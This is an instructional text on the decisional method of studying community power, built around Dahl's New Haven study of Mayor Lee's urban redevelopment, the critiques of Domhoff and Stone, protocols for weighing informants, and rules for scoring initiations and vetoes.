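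Schumaker concluded that elected representatives and ordinary citizens had more influence in Lawrence than economic elites did. He also found that when segments of the community were in conflict, the more advantaged side usually won, although he thought there were arguably legitimate explanations. A study that only listed the leaders in each area would probably have missed the second finding.

His approach took years of work and the help of more than fifty students to cover one small city. If each issue counts once, it also gives a parking lot as much weight as the future of the city manager. The commission had the final say in all three disputes above, so a longer list of this kind does little to answer Petras's complaint about private decisions.

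### Checks for any list of issues

A reader who wants to know whether a list of issues is a fair test can check the following:

1. **Preferences.** For each issue, write down what each group wanted before the decision, and how the researcher knows. Remove the issues where the groups wanted the same thing, or where nobody recorded what they wanted, and see how many remain.
2. **Eligibility.** Look for rules that kept a group out, such as a residence requirement. If there are any, check whether the researcher looked for less formal ways of taking part, such as campaign contributions.
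3. **Earlier limits.** Find out who set the budget or drew up the options before the recorded decision. If that body's choices are missing from the list, add them.
4. **Failed proposals.** Check whether the list includes proposals that someone blocked.
5. **Linked decisions.** Group together the decisions that depended on the same bargain, and count each group once. If a side's lead disappears, its victories came largely from the way the researcher divided up the decisions.
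6. **Omissions.** Ask people from several parts of the city or institution, including those who usually lose, which disputes mattered most to them. Compare their answers with the list, and include private decisions if they mention any.
7. **Dependence on one area.** Remove each area in turn and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the conclusion applies only to that area until someone finds another where the same groups disagreed.

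## Gathering the evidence: interviews, documents and observation in city hall

After choosing which decisions to study, a researcher has to find out who made each proposal, who objected, when each person took a position and how the matter ended. Dahl's team began work in 1957, when six of the seven mayoral elections they studied had already taken place and the Redevelopment Agency was seven years old. They relied mainly on accounts from people who had taken part in the decisions, and also used public records, newspapers, surveys and a year of direct observation.

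### Interviews and observation

In 1957 and 1958 the team interviewed about fifty prominent citizens who had been heavily involved in the decisions. Dahl's informants included Mayor Lee, the redevelopment chief Edward Logue, the president of Yale and a leader of the Chamber of Commerce. Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as what one man promised another over lunch or why an official quietly dropped a plan.

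Participants know much less about people who stayed out of a decision, or whom others kept out. Dahl nevertheless argues in *Who Governs?* that a secret group of Notables is improbable because not one of the fifty hinted at its existence. The argument has some weight, since a group that ran the city would have had trouble hiding from so many active people. But it depends on what the interviewer would have recognized as a hint. Harold Grabino, the Redevelopment Agency employee who expected the First New Haven National Bank to get its land, told Dahl's assistant that nothing could happen in the town without the bank's support. The assistant wrote in his notes that this sounded like a quote from Hunter. Grabino was describing a powerful bank, not a secret group, so his remark does not refute Dahl. But the note does suggest that the assistant was already sorting answers by whose theory they supported.

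Raymond Wolfinger worked at city hall for a year in 1957–58 and watched Lee at close range. Observation has an advantage over later interviews because the observer can write down what people want before anyone knows who will win. The lack of such notes had weakened Dahl's study of the Senate. If Wolfinger heard an official oppose a plan on Monday and support it on Friday, he could record the change and look for its cause, whereas an interviewer three years later would probably hear that the official had always been in favour.

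A year of observing city hall covers only that year's decisions, seen from the mayor's side. If the Economic Notables ruled covertly, they would have done it in private talks in their clubs, homes and offices. From city hall, Wolfinger would have seen the results when someone telephoned the mayor, but not the talks themselves. An observer may also come to share the outlook of the people he works with. In a later book, Wolfinger wrote that Lee had accepted the "enlightened values" he met at Yale, a phrase that praises Yale as well as describing Lee.

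### Records, newspapers and surveys

Public records are best for establishing what happened and when. Dahl took property assessments from the city's files, and incomes and schooling from a special tabulation of the 1950 census by ward. These figures still need interpreting. The New Haven Taxpayers Research Council calculated that properties sold in 1957 had assessments averaging 49.2 per cent of their price. At that ratio, the United Illuminating Company's property, assessed at $22 million, would be worth about $45 million, but the ratio may not apply, because a power company's plant is seldom sold. Lee had been on the Council's board when he became mayor. That probably didn't affect the average, but it shows how few organizations in a city of this size had no connection to the people under study.

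Official papers are weaker evidence of who was behind a decision. Minutes record who proposed a motion but usually not who asked him to. Dahl describes the same problem in his example of a company president whose policies all came from the head of sales.

Newspapers supply dates and show what people said in public at the time. John Day Jackson owned and published both of New Haven's newspapers. He was also one of the few individuals among the city's fifty largest property owners, so researchers could not assume his papers were impartial about redevelopment or tax rates.

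One survey covered the subleaders, whose occupations and social backgrounds helped Dahl judge whether leaders came from a single stratum. Another covered voters. Dahl and Flanigan (1975), in *New Haven Community Study, 1959*, describe how they drew the sample from the registration lists for the 1958 election, as revised through June 1959. They started at a random point in each ward's list and took names at regular intervals, so that each ward had the same share of the sample as it had of the city's registered voters. For example, in a ward with 3,000 registered voters that needed 20 respondents, an interviewer would visit every 150th person on the list. If that person had died or left New Haven, the researchers chose a replacement from the same ward.

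The survey reached 525 voters, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for the whole city. The 33 wards had an average of only 16 respondents each, too few for reliable comparisons between wards. Interviewers asked about interest in politics, party, membership of organizations, local problems, contact with local leaders, and whether respondents thought they could affect what happened. The answers are evidence about indirect influence and about how many citizens ever tried to influence decisions directly, but they can't show who initiated a particular policy.

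Dahl and Flanigan deliberately underrepresented nonvoters by using registration lists. This makes sense in a study of how voters influence elected leaders, but it is a drawback in a search for grievances that never reached city hall, because adults who had never registered were probably less likely to have pressed a complaint. The replacement rule also removed anyone who had left the city, including people who left when redevelopment took their homes.

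### From several sources to one account

To reconstruct a decision, the researcher first builds a chronology from dated records such as applications, votes, appointments, letters and newspaper reports. The researcher then notes who was in office or in the room at each date, and interviews them separately about what they wanted and did. Comparing their answers with the chronology often settles a question without the researcher having to judge who is honest.

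Lee told Dahl that redevelopment in New Haven "began in February of '55," the month Logue became Redevelopment Administrator. But Dahl's own list starts with the creation of the Redevelopment Agency in 1950. Lee's date is a fair one for when his own team took full charge, but a researcher who used it to determine who made the first proposal would be wrong to leave out the previous five years, when other people could have initiated something.

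Disagreements about motives are harder to settle. Lee said that business leaders were hesitant to help him and that he had trouble finding a chairman for the Citizens Action Commission. According to Domhoff, who read the interview transcripts, Logue and the law professor Eugene Rostow told Dahl that the commission started slowly because they did not want the Chamber of Commerce to run it and preferred to wait until they could include labour leaders and liberals. Both accounts may be partly true, but Lee's suggests that the businessmen had to be pushed, while the other suggests that the mayor's men were holding them back.

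Letters could help distinguish the two explanations. If Lee invited several businessmen early in 1954 and they refused, that supports his version. If he invited nobody for months, the delay was his own choice. If no letters survive, the researcher can still record that Lee created the commission, but should report both explanations and draw no conclusion from the delay about what business wanted.

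Agreement between informants is weaker evidence when their accounts are not independent. Suppose each of three people has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about who proposed a project. If they err independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 per cent. If they work in the same office and all repeat its story, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Logue, Grabino and Ralph Taylor, the director of the Redevelopment Agency, all worked on Lee's programme, so where the agency's reputation was at stake, their agreement should count as little more than one account.

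### Informants with careers at stake

The worst case is an informant who was central to the decisions and also needs a particular story told about them. Domhoff regards Lee and Logue as Dahl's main informants, and both had a large stake in redevelopment. Lee hoped to become governor of Connecticut or a United States senator, and the programme was his best claim to either office. He had also spent about a decade in public relations at Yale, so he was unusually good at telling a story. Logue was building a career in redevelopment and later held major posts in Boston and New York.

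This kind of bias leaves signs. The informant always had the idea first, his predecessors appear only as obstacles, and the people he had to persuade become more reluctant each time he tells the story. In Dahl's book, for example, Lee and Logue inherited a Redevelopment Agency director and soon replaced him because, in their view, he "lacked the drive and zeal they wanted." He had the best reason to contradict them, so a researcher should interview him before accepting that the earlier delays were his fault.

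Self-interest does not always lead people to claim credit, however. Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that Lee and Logue had repeatedly said in public that their first project depended on Yale's offer to buy the land. Thanking Yale at a public luncheon was good politics, but they could gain more by stressing their own skill in a private interview with a political scientist. Comparing what an informant said to different audiences is therefore a useful check. Griswold also said that Yale's offer was not "sheer altruism," since the university was short of housing. This remark deserves extra weight because a university president would normally prefer to sound generous.

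A leader of the Chamber of Commerce told Dahl that the Chamber had suggested the plan and that Lee "took the ball and has been throwing it ever since." New Haven's programme was famous by then, so business leaders had as much reason as the mayor to exaggerate their part in starting it.

### Memory and publicity

Even honest informants forget, and some of the decisions on Dahl's list were more than ten years old when the team asked about them. Domhoff adds that people tend to remember events in terms of personalities, so they recall a forceful mayor and forget a change in federal law that made his success possible.

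He also warns against trusting a consensus, because everyone may have learned the same story from the same publicity. This was likely in New Haven, where *Time*, *Life*, *Harper's* and the *Saturday Evening Post* all ran articles about Lee's programme. A public relations employee of an organization that promoted urban renewal wrote the one in *Harper's*. Lee had hundreds of copies of such articles mailed to potential supporters. Readers could easily have confused what they had seen with what they had read.

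Researchers can detect this by comparing later memories with documents written before the publicity began. Accounts of the 1953 election often describe Lee as campaigning on rebuilding New Haven, but Domhoff found no sign of this in one local paper's detailed coverage of the campaign. Evidence he found in other archives also contradicts parts of Dahl's account of business and Yale.

Domhoff concludes that researchers can rarely use the decisional method until internal documents become available, and that Dahl should never have attempted a study based on interviews. Waiting for documents is sound advice for the early years of redevelopment, where the memories were oldest and the programme's reputation had the most influence on them. It is much less persuasive for the decisions of 1957 to 1959, which the team could follow more or less as they happened. Waiting also loses evidence, since witnesses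 die and many important bargains are never written down. Minutes are no more neutral than interviews, because the secretary who writes them works for one of the parties. Domhoff interviewed business leaders and planners for a book he published in 1978, when their memories were some twenty years older than those Dahl had collected, although he had documents to check them against.

### A Yale team and a former Yale employee

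Lee had run Yale's public relations office from 1944 until his election. Logue had two Yale degrees and was the son-in-law of the dean of Yale College. In his review, Wrong wrote that Dahl's post at Yale and Lee's former job there gave Dahl "peculiar advantages of access" to influential people in city government, though he did not think this in any way invalidated the findings.

Few mayors would let a graduate student work in city hall for a year, and no later researcher could go back and watch Lee in 1957. The interviews also reached people while they were still in office. Dahl kept the records and later gave Domhoff access to the transcripts, which became some of the best evidence against Dahl's own book.

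Wrong was probably too relaxed about the drawbacks. Dahl presumed that if the Economic Notables ruled covertly, Yale's top officers would be among them. His team was therefore investigating whether its own employer had power, partly by interviewing Yale's president and a mayor who had recently been Yale's spokesman. This could affect the results even if nobody lied, because people often take their own institution's activities for granted and do not think to ask about them.

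In one interview, Dahl told Taylor that he did not understand why Senator Prescott Bush of Connecticut had been so helpful to the city, and that he should have asked Logue the night before. Taylor said he had never asked Logue directly either, but mentioned that Bush sat on the Yale Corporation, the university's board of trustees. The transcript has a gap just after this, where the typist could not make out the tape. Dahl interviewed well here, since he noticed what he had missed and asked the next person. The exchange also shows that Dahl, who worked at Yale, had not known about a connection that ran through its own board.

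### A protocol for weighing sources

A researcher can apply the following steps to each decision:

1. **Record two dates for every statement:** when the event happened and when the informant described it. Treat accounts given more than a year or two later as leads to check.
2. **Write down what each informant stood to gain** from his version, including office, reputation and loyalty to an employer. Give more weight to what he admits against his own interest.
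3. **Group informants who worked together** or who probably learned the story from the same publicity, and count each group as one source.
4. **Find someone who lost,** such as a defeated opponent, a dismissed official or an owner who had to sell, and ask for that person's account.
5. **Look for an earlier proposal.** Before crediting anyone with an initiation, search for dated papers from the other parties as well as from the person claiming credit.
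6. **Grade the evidence.** Call a claim *documented* if papers from the time support it, *corroborated* if independent informants agree on it, and *claimed* if it rests on one person or one group.
7. **Count twice,** first with every claim and then without those graded as merely claimed. If a different side comes out ahead, report both results.
8. **Keep the transcripts and notes,** with the researcher's comments separate from the informant's words, so that someone who disagrees can check them.

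## Reconstructing a decision: Mayor Lee and urban redevelopment

Dahl gave redevelopment a chapter in his 1961 book, and Wolfinger returned to it in *The Politics of Progress* (1974), drawing on his year in city hall. Both credited the programme mainly to Mayor Lee and his staff, whereas Domhoff credits downtown business and Yale. To judge who proposed or blocked what, a reader first needs to know how a city could buy a neighbourhood, demolish it and sell the land for less than it had paid.

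### How federal renewal worked

Private companies could seldom make money by rebuilding a slum. A crowded tenement earned its owner rent, so a buyer had to pay for that income and then pay again to pull the building down. By the time the site was empty, it had cost more than a builder would give for it. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government covered most of this loss:

1. The city's redevelopment agency chose a run-down area and drew up a plan for it, often with a federal advance to pay for the surveys.
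2. Once federal officials and the city's legislature had approved the plan, the agency bought the properties. If an owner refused to sell, it could take the property through the courts and pay compensation.
3. The agency moved the occupants out, demolished the buildings and laid new streets and pipes.
4. It sold or leased the land to a developer who agreed to build what the plan called for. The price reflected the new use, and was usually far below what the agency had spent. Officials called the difference the write-down.
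5. The federal government paid two-thirds of the net cost, which is everything the agency had spent minus what it received for the land. The city paid the other third, and could count schools, streets and other public works that served the area towards its share.

Suppose an agency spends $9 million to buy and clear an area and sells the land for $3 million. The net cost is $6 million, so the federal grant is $4 million and the city owes $2 million. If the city was going to build a $2 million school there anyway, and federal officials count its full cost toward the city's share, the city gets a cleared district at no extra cost. A mayor who understood these rules could do far more than one who did not.

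The agency needed cash long before it had any land to sell, so the federal government also lent it working capital. The agency repaid the loan from the land sales and the grant. Adding a project's loan to its grant therefore overstates the subsidy.

The city faced the most risk after demolition, because if nobody bought the land, it had a loan to repay and an empty site that brought in no taxes. City and federal officials therefore wanted a committed buyer before demolition began. This gave likely buyers a kind of veto, since a company or university could stop a project by declining to commit, and its opposition would not appear in any minutes.

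The 1949 Act had largely confined aid to areas that were mostly housing before or after rebuilding. In August 1954 Congress let a tenth of the grant money go to other projects, which made it easier to rebuild downtown business districts. It also required each city to have a general programme for dealing with blight, including some way for citizens to take part.

Domhoff argues that the programme could not advance in New Haven or anywhere else until this change. He adds that, in New Haven, the state's highest court also had to rule renewal constitutional and the state highway commission had to agree to pay for the Oak Street highway. "Anywhere else" goes too far, because other cities had begun clearing land under the 1949 Act. But his argument does expose a weakness in the case for Lee, who took office in January 1954, seven months before Congress acted. Comparing New Haven before and after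 his election therefore cannot separate his effect from that of the new law. The law was the same for every city, though, and nearly a decade later many cities of New Haven's size still had no project in execution. The law can help explain when New Haven's programme took off, but not why it grew so large.

### Plans without a programme, 1941 to 1953

New Haven began planning redevelopment more than a decade before its redevelopment programme started. In 1941 the City Plan Commission, led by Angus Fraser, a telephone company executive, hired Maurice Rotival, a French planner teaching at Yale, to design a new layout for the city with two partners. Rotival wanted to bring the highways into the centre, restore downtown as a place to shop, clear slums and keep them from surrounding Yale. In 1943 he and his partners produced a more detailed study of the southwest of the city, which included the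 Oak Street neighbourhood.

The Chamber of Commerce helped push for the 1941 plan, and the mayor at the time was at first reluctant to spend the money. Domhoff interviewed three of the planners, who all remembered Chamber leaders taking great interest in the work. The commission's minutes show no other group with as much interest. He takes this as proof that Dahl was wrong to date the planning to Lee's time as mayor.

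The documents show that other people had many of the ideas first, but the 1943 report led to almost no clearance for over a decade. The city created a Redevelopment Agency in 1950, under the Republican mayor William Celentano, but the agency had not cleared Oak Street when he left office. Dahl emphasized that Celentano was anxious to keep the Notables' support, and that the Notables could neither agree on a redevelopment programme nor put one through. In this account, redevelopment stalled because it needed the consent of many separate people and no one in office had brought them together, not because anyone vetoed it.

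The city eventually adopted parts of Rotival's proposal, but under a different mayor and a different law. This makes credit hard to assign, since both the planners and Lee contributed. The fairest record would list Rotival as the first to propose the clearance and Lee as the person who got the city to adopt it.

### Lee's election and Logue's appointment

Lee lost the mayoral elections of 1949 and 1951, the second by two votes, and won in 1953. According to *Richard Lee's Urban Renewal in New Haven*, he later said that after waiting so long he had decided "I wasn't going to be an ordinary mayor."

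Lee told Dahl that his commitment to redevelopment dated from the 1951 campaign, when he visited a dark tenement on Oak Street that smelled so bad he went outside, sat on the kerb and was sick. The only evidence for the story is Lee's own memory, and it makes him look good, though it may well be true. QU Journalism's *How New Haven’s urban renewal in the 1960s continues to influence the city* reports that many former residents described the street as "bustling," with grocers, butchers, tailors and street vendors. The two descriptions are compatible, since a busy shopping street can have terrible housing behind it. A researcher could check both against the studies of the area that C. E. A. Winslow, a public health professor at Yale, made with his students in the preceding decade.

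Edward Logue, a young lawyer, joined Lee's staff and became Development Administrator in February 1955. He coordinated the city departments whose work affected renewal and could settle disputes between them, such as those between planners and building inspectors. Dahl's interviews with both men, and Wolfinger's observations in 1957 and 1958, support the view that Lee and Logue worked as partners. Lee handled the politics and the public, while Logue handled federal officials and the details of projects.

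Money helped make this arrangement possible. Stone and Whelan, in *Through A Glass Darkly*, point out that the Redevelopment Agency answered to the mayor rather than the Board of Aldermen, and that federal and foundation grants paid for most of its work. The aldermen were therefore largely shut out. Their low profile in Dahl's record reflects how little influence they had over redevelopment, though they may still have wanted some.

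Some of the programme's earliest outside money came from the New Haven Foundation, a local charitable fund with links to the city's main banks and companies, which gave $5,000 in 1954 and $30,000 in 1955. Domhoff notes that Dahl does not mention these gifts. They were far smaller than the federal grants, but they came when the programme was still getting started.

### The Citizens Action Commission

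In 1954 Lee created the Citizens Action Commission. Its members included bankers, manufacturers, labour leaders and the president of Yale, and its committees eventually involved more than 400 people. Lee boasted to Dahl that it was "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven," because its members controlled wealth and industries, headed unions and had prestige from years of civic work.

Dahl then looked for evidence that any of the commission's members had used this power against the mayor. He found that, apart from trivial instances, the commission had never initiated, opposed, vetoed or altered a proposal that Lee and Logue brought to it. He relied mainly on what the participants told him. If the record is accurate, the commission as a body had almost no direct influence on the programme.

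Dahl did not conclude that the commission's members were puppets, because he believed that they sincerely favoured redevelopment and that Lee and Logue shaped their proposals in advance to suit what such people would accept. If he was right, the members had indirect influence. The commission also protected the programme, since conservative businessmen were less likely to attack a plan that leading bankers had endorsed, and unions were less likely to attack one that a labour leader had endorsed. In addition, the commission gave New Haven something to show federal officials who wanted evidence of citizen participation.

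The commission's unbroken agreement with Lee therefore has at least three possible explanations. The members may have done what Lee wanted, Lee may have done what he thought they wanted, or both may have wanted the same thing from the start. Interviews about the meetings cannot distinguish these, because the meetings would have looked the same in each case, but early drafts of the plans could. If Logue removed a street-widening from a plan after a banker telephoned, and the commission then approved the revised plan unanimously, the banker had influenced the plan. If the drafts never changed after such conversations, the case for Lee's dominance would be much stronger.

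### Oak Street

The first large area to be cleared was Oak Street, which separated the Yale medical school from the rest of the university. The federal government provided about $7.65 million in loan and grant funds, and the city cleared the area between 1955 and 1957. The Oak Street Connector took part of the land.

Dahl credits the planners and the existing agency with a part in the project's origins, and Lee and Logue with getting it done. They had to satisfy federal officials, reach terms with the state over the highway and find someone to take the land. Yale's offer to buy helped with the land. State highway officials delayed matters because, according to Domhoff, they did not think the connector was necessary. The evidence is strongest for the formal steps, such as grant approvals and the highway agreement, which left dated documents. It is weaker on who persuaded whom, because that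 depends largely on the recollections of people who worked for the programme.

The residents neither proposed the project nor stopped it. Most tenants had no property to sell, so they had no price to bargain over. The method records no defeat for a family that moved away without formally protesting.

### Church Street

The Church Street project was a much larger gamble. Lee and Logue planned to clear several downtown blocks for new stores, offices, a hotel and parking. They recruited Roger Stevens, a New York real-estate developer, and announced the plan in 1957. Wolfinger was then working in city hall, so the team could watch this decision develop.

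The federal government committed a grant of $13.3 million and a loan of $25.8 million. If the grant covered the usual two-thirds, the net cost was about $20 million and the city had to contribute nearly $7 million. The loan was almost twice the grant because the city had to buy and clear expensive downtown property before it received anything for the land. If the city borrowed the full amount, the grant would cover all but $12.5 million, which the city would have to repay from land sales and its own funds, so losing the developer would have been a disaster.

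Many small merchants in the area faced eviction, and they had more means of resisting than the Oak Street tenants because they could organize and hire lawyers. Lawsuits delayed the project, as did the search for financing and large tenants, but the merchants did not stop it. Even in the mid-1960s the centre seemed likely to fail, until Lee persuaded Macy's to open a branch there. Macy's could have damaged the plan more by refusing than all the small shops had by protesting.

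*Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern* (Stone, 1993) quotes Wolfinger attributing the project's survival to four advantages: the administration's technical expertise, its skill at publicity, Lee's control of both the city government and his party, and his alliance with business and Yale. The alliance gives business a more important part than a simple story of a heroic mayor would, though in this account Lee still put the alliance together.

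A reconstruction that started with the official vote could miss much of how a decision was made, as a case from another city shows. Plager and Handler (1966), in *The Politics of Planning for Urban Redevelopment*, studied a downtown shopping project in a midwestern city they call Center City. The city council endorsed the project unanimously on 15 May 1961, the night its promoters first presented it in public, and passed the necessary zoning changes within 35 days. But a lawyer and a merchant had already been working on it for well over a year. A national retail chain had set up a company to buy options on the land, with the lawyer's secretaries as its officers. The promoters had also privately consulted the mayor and briefed the council members.

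The council had no independent studies and relied on the promoters' figures, which put the city's contribution at about $1.86 million. Plager and Handler calculated it at more than $4.5 million. They argue that the side with both political and planning skills wins, because opponents without experts cannot challenge a technical plan. The private promoters had those skills in Center City, while in Dahl's New Haven Lee and Logue had them inside the government, which helps explain why the businessmen on the commission had so little to add.

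### Five patterns of leadership

Dahl used these reconstructions to choose among the five ways in which a city's leaders might coordinate their policies.

| Pattern | How leaders coordinate | Where Dahl found it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert integration by Economic Notables | Wealthy businessmen agree on policy in private, and officials carry it out | Nowhere in the New Haven he studied |
| Executive-centered coalition | An elected executive joins several groups together, and their leaders depend on him more than he depends on any one of them | Under Lee |
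| Coalition of chieftains | Leaders of similar strength trade information and favours until they agree | Briefly, just before Lee's coalition |
| Independent sovereignties with spheres of influence | Each issue-area has its own leaders, who leave the others alone | Before 1953 |
| Rival sovereignties fighting it out | Leaders with incompatible aims settle matters by votes, courts or elections | Between the political parties throughout |

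Whether separate leaders fight depends on whether one side's gain is the other's loss. A school official and a redevelopment official can usually both get what they want, so each respects the other's territory and leaves existing arrangements alone. This fits the slow progress of redevelopment before 1953, because a programme that needed land, highways, taxes and votes crossed everyone's territory. Two parties can't share the mayor's office, so they fight over it and appeal to the public for support.

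Dahl admitted that an executive-centered coalition and a coalition of chieftains differ in degree. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask who would lose more if a partner left. Lee could probably have replaced a banker who resigned from the Citizens Action Commission, but the commission might not have survived if Lee had lost an election. This test is sensible, but it depends on guesses about events that did not happen, and Yale would have been harder to replace than one banker.

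In *Who Governs?*, Dahl argues against covert rule partly by comparing New Haven with other cities. Wherever Notables were said to rule secretly, scholars and journalists had discovered it without much trouble, so a New Haven group that left no clues after several years of research seemed improbable. But nobody can count the secret groups that researchers failed to discover. The argument works better against a group that met regularly and gave orders than against one whose members rarely needed to speak because officials already knew what they wanted.

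If a covert elite rules, winning an election changes little, but an executive-centered coalition can come to power through an election and can fall apart when its leader can no longer reconcile its members.

### What held the coalition together, and what limited Lee

Lee had votes, federal money, a skilled staff and a talent for publicity. He won re-election in 1955 with nearly two-thirds of the vote, which he and other leaders could interpret as support for redevelopment. But votes alone would not have kept bankers and party politicians together. According to Stone, each partner also gained something from the programme. Lee could make his name with it, his professional staff could advance their careers, party leaders had jobs and contracts to distribute, and business and Yale got a chance to improve their surroundings. New schools and housing for the elderly helped to win over people who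 gained little from the larger projects.

Lee could not give orders to most of these people. Dahl pictured him at the centre of overlapping circles of leaders. The clearest evidence of his limits is the defeat of a new city charter that would have increased the mayor's formal authority. He could rebuild downtown through an agency that the aldermen barely controlled, but the old arrangements continued in other parts of government.

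Lee also faced limits from outside the city. *Saving America's Cities*, the historian Lizabeth Cohen's book about Logue, describes Lee's testimony at a commission hearing in the 1960s. In an extract published by Literary Hub, Lee complains of too little federal money, too little replacement housing for people displaced by renewal, and no authority over the suburbs. These complaints would suit a mayor who wanted to blame others, but the one about housing also admits a serious failing in his own programme.

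### What became of the programme

Lee served eight terms and left office at the end of 1969. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in renewal grants, more than twice as much as the next-highest cities, Newark ($453) and Boston ($409). Stone estimates that redevelopment displaced 20 per cent of the city's population, roughly 30,000 people. According to Domhoff, displaced Black residents ended up crowded into public housing and other segregated neighbourhoods.

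New Haven had several days of riots in August 1967. An open letter to Lee afterwards called the Redevelopment Agency "an invading army" and blamed the Oak Street Connector for wiping out a neighbourhood. The letter is good evidence of how angry some residents were, but it can't show how much renewal contributed to the riots, since many cities with smaller programmes also had riots.

Later judgements are mostly harsh. Mother Jones (2000) called the clearance of Oak Street a "big mistake" that imposed planners' ideas on a viable community. New Haven Independent's *Urban Renewal, Re-Re-Re-Considered* reports that Cohen concluded Logue largely failed in New Haven, though she found the experiment more idealistic than people assume and thought parts of it worked. CPTV, the state's public broadcaster, puts the federal money at $120 million and calls the results catastrophic, but it blames Interstate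 91, a highway project outside the renewal programme. New Haven also lost factory jobs and middle-class residents to the suburbs, as many old industrial cities did, so its later poverty is weak evidence against Lee's programme. The destruction of homes is much stronger evidence, because the city chose which streets to clear.

By 2014 the city was planning to remove part of the Oak Street Connector and build apartments, shops and offices there, to reconnect the neighbourhoods that the road had separated.

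### Stone's reading of the coalition

Clarence Stone, a political scientist known for his work on Atlanta, accepts much of Dahl's description of Lee's coalition but explains its power differently. Dahl defines power as power over someone, while Stone is interested in the power to get something done, which he calls social production. In his view, winning an election gives a mayor very little capacity to govern, because private owners control most of the investment, land and expertise that a large project needs. A mayor gains that capacity by forming a lasting alliance with people who have those resources, which Stone calls a regime.

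This changes the explanation of why redevelopment came first, which Stone argues was because it was feasible. A few partners with ample resources could carry it out, federal money rewarded them for cooperating, and the programme produced contracts and jobs to share. School reform needed the cooperation of far more people and offered fewer rewards. Many people in New Haven vaguely wanted a better city, but that does not explain a programme that displaced a fifth of the population. Leaders tend to adopt goals they can achieve, so the available partners helped to shape what Lee wanted.

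If Stone is right, decision reconstruction has a gap even when every fact is correct. The method compares what people wanted with what happened, and treats their preferences as settled before the contest. Lee may have won on redevelopment partly because he had come to want what Yale and the banks could help him do. His own account does not show whether this happened, because he dated his commitment to 1951, two years after the federal government began offering money for slum clearance in 1949.

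Stone does not claim that such coalitions always win. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, small property owners forced a referendum and stopped the city's redevelopment programme. He also does not think that business simply imposed its will on Lee. He convincingly explains why the coalition held together by showing what each partner contributed and received. He is less convincing when he suggests that federal policy offered no similar inducement to other coalitions. After Congress passed the Housing Act of 1937, organized labour and New Haven's Democratic mayor used federal money to build public housing, and the first project housed 487 families in racially segregated buildings. So another alliance was possible in the same city, and the 1949 Act also authorized public housing. A better test of Stone's argument would compare what Lee sought for housing with what he sought for downtown, and examine which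 of his partners were willing to help with each.

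## Scoring initiations, vetoes and successes

The reconstructions of Oak Street and Church Street each include dozens of people. To determine which people had the most influence, Dahl tallied their successes and defeats. The result depends on what the researcher counts as a proposal, a veto and a success.

### The scoring rule

In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes quotes Dahl's rule. For each decision, Dahl's team noted who had initiated a proposal that was finally adopted, who had vetoed a proposal made by someone else, and who had made a proposal that others turned down. Adopted proposals and vetoes counted as successes, and rejected proposals as defeats. Dahl regarded the people with the largest share of all the successes as the most influential. A researcher can apply the rule to any issue-area as follows:

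1. List every proposal that someone put forward in each decision, including those that failed.
2. Write down who initiated each proposal and who opposed it.
3. Record whether the city adopted or rejected it.
4. If the city adopted it, give the initiator a success. If an opponent stopped it, give the opponent a success and the initiator a defeat.
5. Add up each person's successes, divide by the total for everyone, and rank people by the result.

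Lee and Logue scored highest in redevelopment. *Contentious Urban Redevelopment* (2005), a study of land-use disputes in Pittsburgh, summarizes Dahl's finding as control by a unified group of government professionals: the mayor, the development administrator and the director of the redevelopment agency. In education, people with posts in the school system or city hall had most of the successes.

Lee's and Logue's shares also depend on how the researcher credits joint proposals, because the two men worked as partners. Suppose they initiate six successful proposals together and six other people initiate one each. If each man gets full credit for the joint proposals, the two have 12 of 18 credited successes, or two-thirds. If they split the credit, they have six of 12, or half. Both methods are reasonable, but a reader can't interpret the share without knowing which one the researcher used.

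A group with a low score may still have gotten what it wanted at times. Dahl wrote that the Notables sometimes had their way and sometimes did not, like other groups in the city, from Black residents of Dixwell Avenue to schoolteachers. Peter Morriss, in *Power in New Haven*, quotes a critic's reply that no decision-maker between 1950 and 1957 seems to have been Black. Both statements could be true, because a group can get its way through proposals that other people make.

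### Five proposals and four people

An invented city shows how much the choice of measure matters. Adams is the mayor, Baker runs the schools, Cole is a banker and Diaz leads a union. The last column gives a researcher's estimate of each proposal's importance, from 1 to 10.

| Proposal | Initiated by | Opposed by | Outcome | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a convention hall downtown | Cole | Adams | Adopted | 10 |
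| Keep the library open longer | Adams | Nobody | Adopted | 1 |
| Install new street lights | Adams | Cole | Adopted | 1 |
| Build a swimming pool on a school field | Adams | Baker | Rejected | 3 |
| Raise pay on city building contracts | Diaz | Adams | Rejected | 2 |

The scores below give Baker a veto on the pool and Adams a veto on the pay rise, assuming that each one's opposition stopped the proposal. Opposing a proposal that passes counts as a defeat.

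| Person | Successes | Defeats | Success rate | Successes weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 3 | 2 | 60% | 4 |
| Baker | 1 | 0 | 100% | 3 |
| Cole | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| Diaz | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Adams has the most successes, three of the five. Baker has the best success rate, and Cole leads once the researcher weights the successes by importance. Dahl's measure would put Adams first with a 60 per cent share, and Baker and Cole would tie at 20 per cent each.

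A count of successes favours people who make many proposals, as a mayor does in his job. A success rate corrects for this, but it is unreliable when someone has acted only once or twice. If Baker had made one more proposal and lost, his rate would have fallen to 50 per cent. A cautious official can also keep a perfect rate by proposing only what everyone already supports.

Dahl's rule has no entry for someone who opposes a proposal that passes. The merchants who sued over the Church Street project therefore get neither a success nor a defeat, the same score as people who took no part. Leaving out failed opposition also raises Adams's success rate to 75 per cent and Cole's to 100 per cent, the same as Baker's. Recording it takes little work and shows who tried and lost.

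### Equal weights and partial victories

Dahl gave every success the same weight, so getting the eye-testing programme adopted counted as much as getting the new high schools built. Equal weights are an opinion, and an implausible one when a list mixes large decisions with small ones, although Dahl selected the issue-areas for their importance, which ruled out the most trivial disputes. The best defence of equal weights is that any other weights would also be the researcher's opinion. Dahl had already argued, in the paper that defined power as a difference between two probabilities, that different kinds of influence have no common unit.

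A researcher can report the weight at which the ranking changes. In the invented city, Cole leads if the convention hall's weight is above 4, and Adams leads if it is below 4. Someone who doubts that the hall deserves a 10 may still be sure that it deserves more than 4, given that the street lights have a weight of 1. If reasonable people would disagree about whether the hall's weight should be above or below 4, the evidence does not show whether Adams or Cole was more influential.

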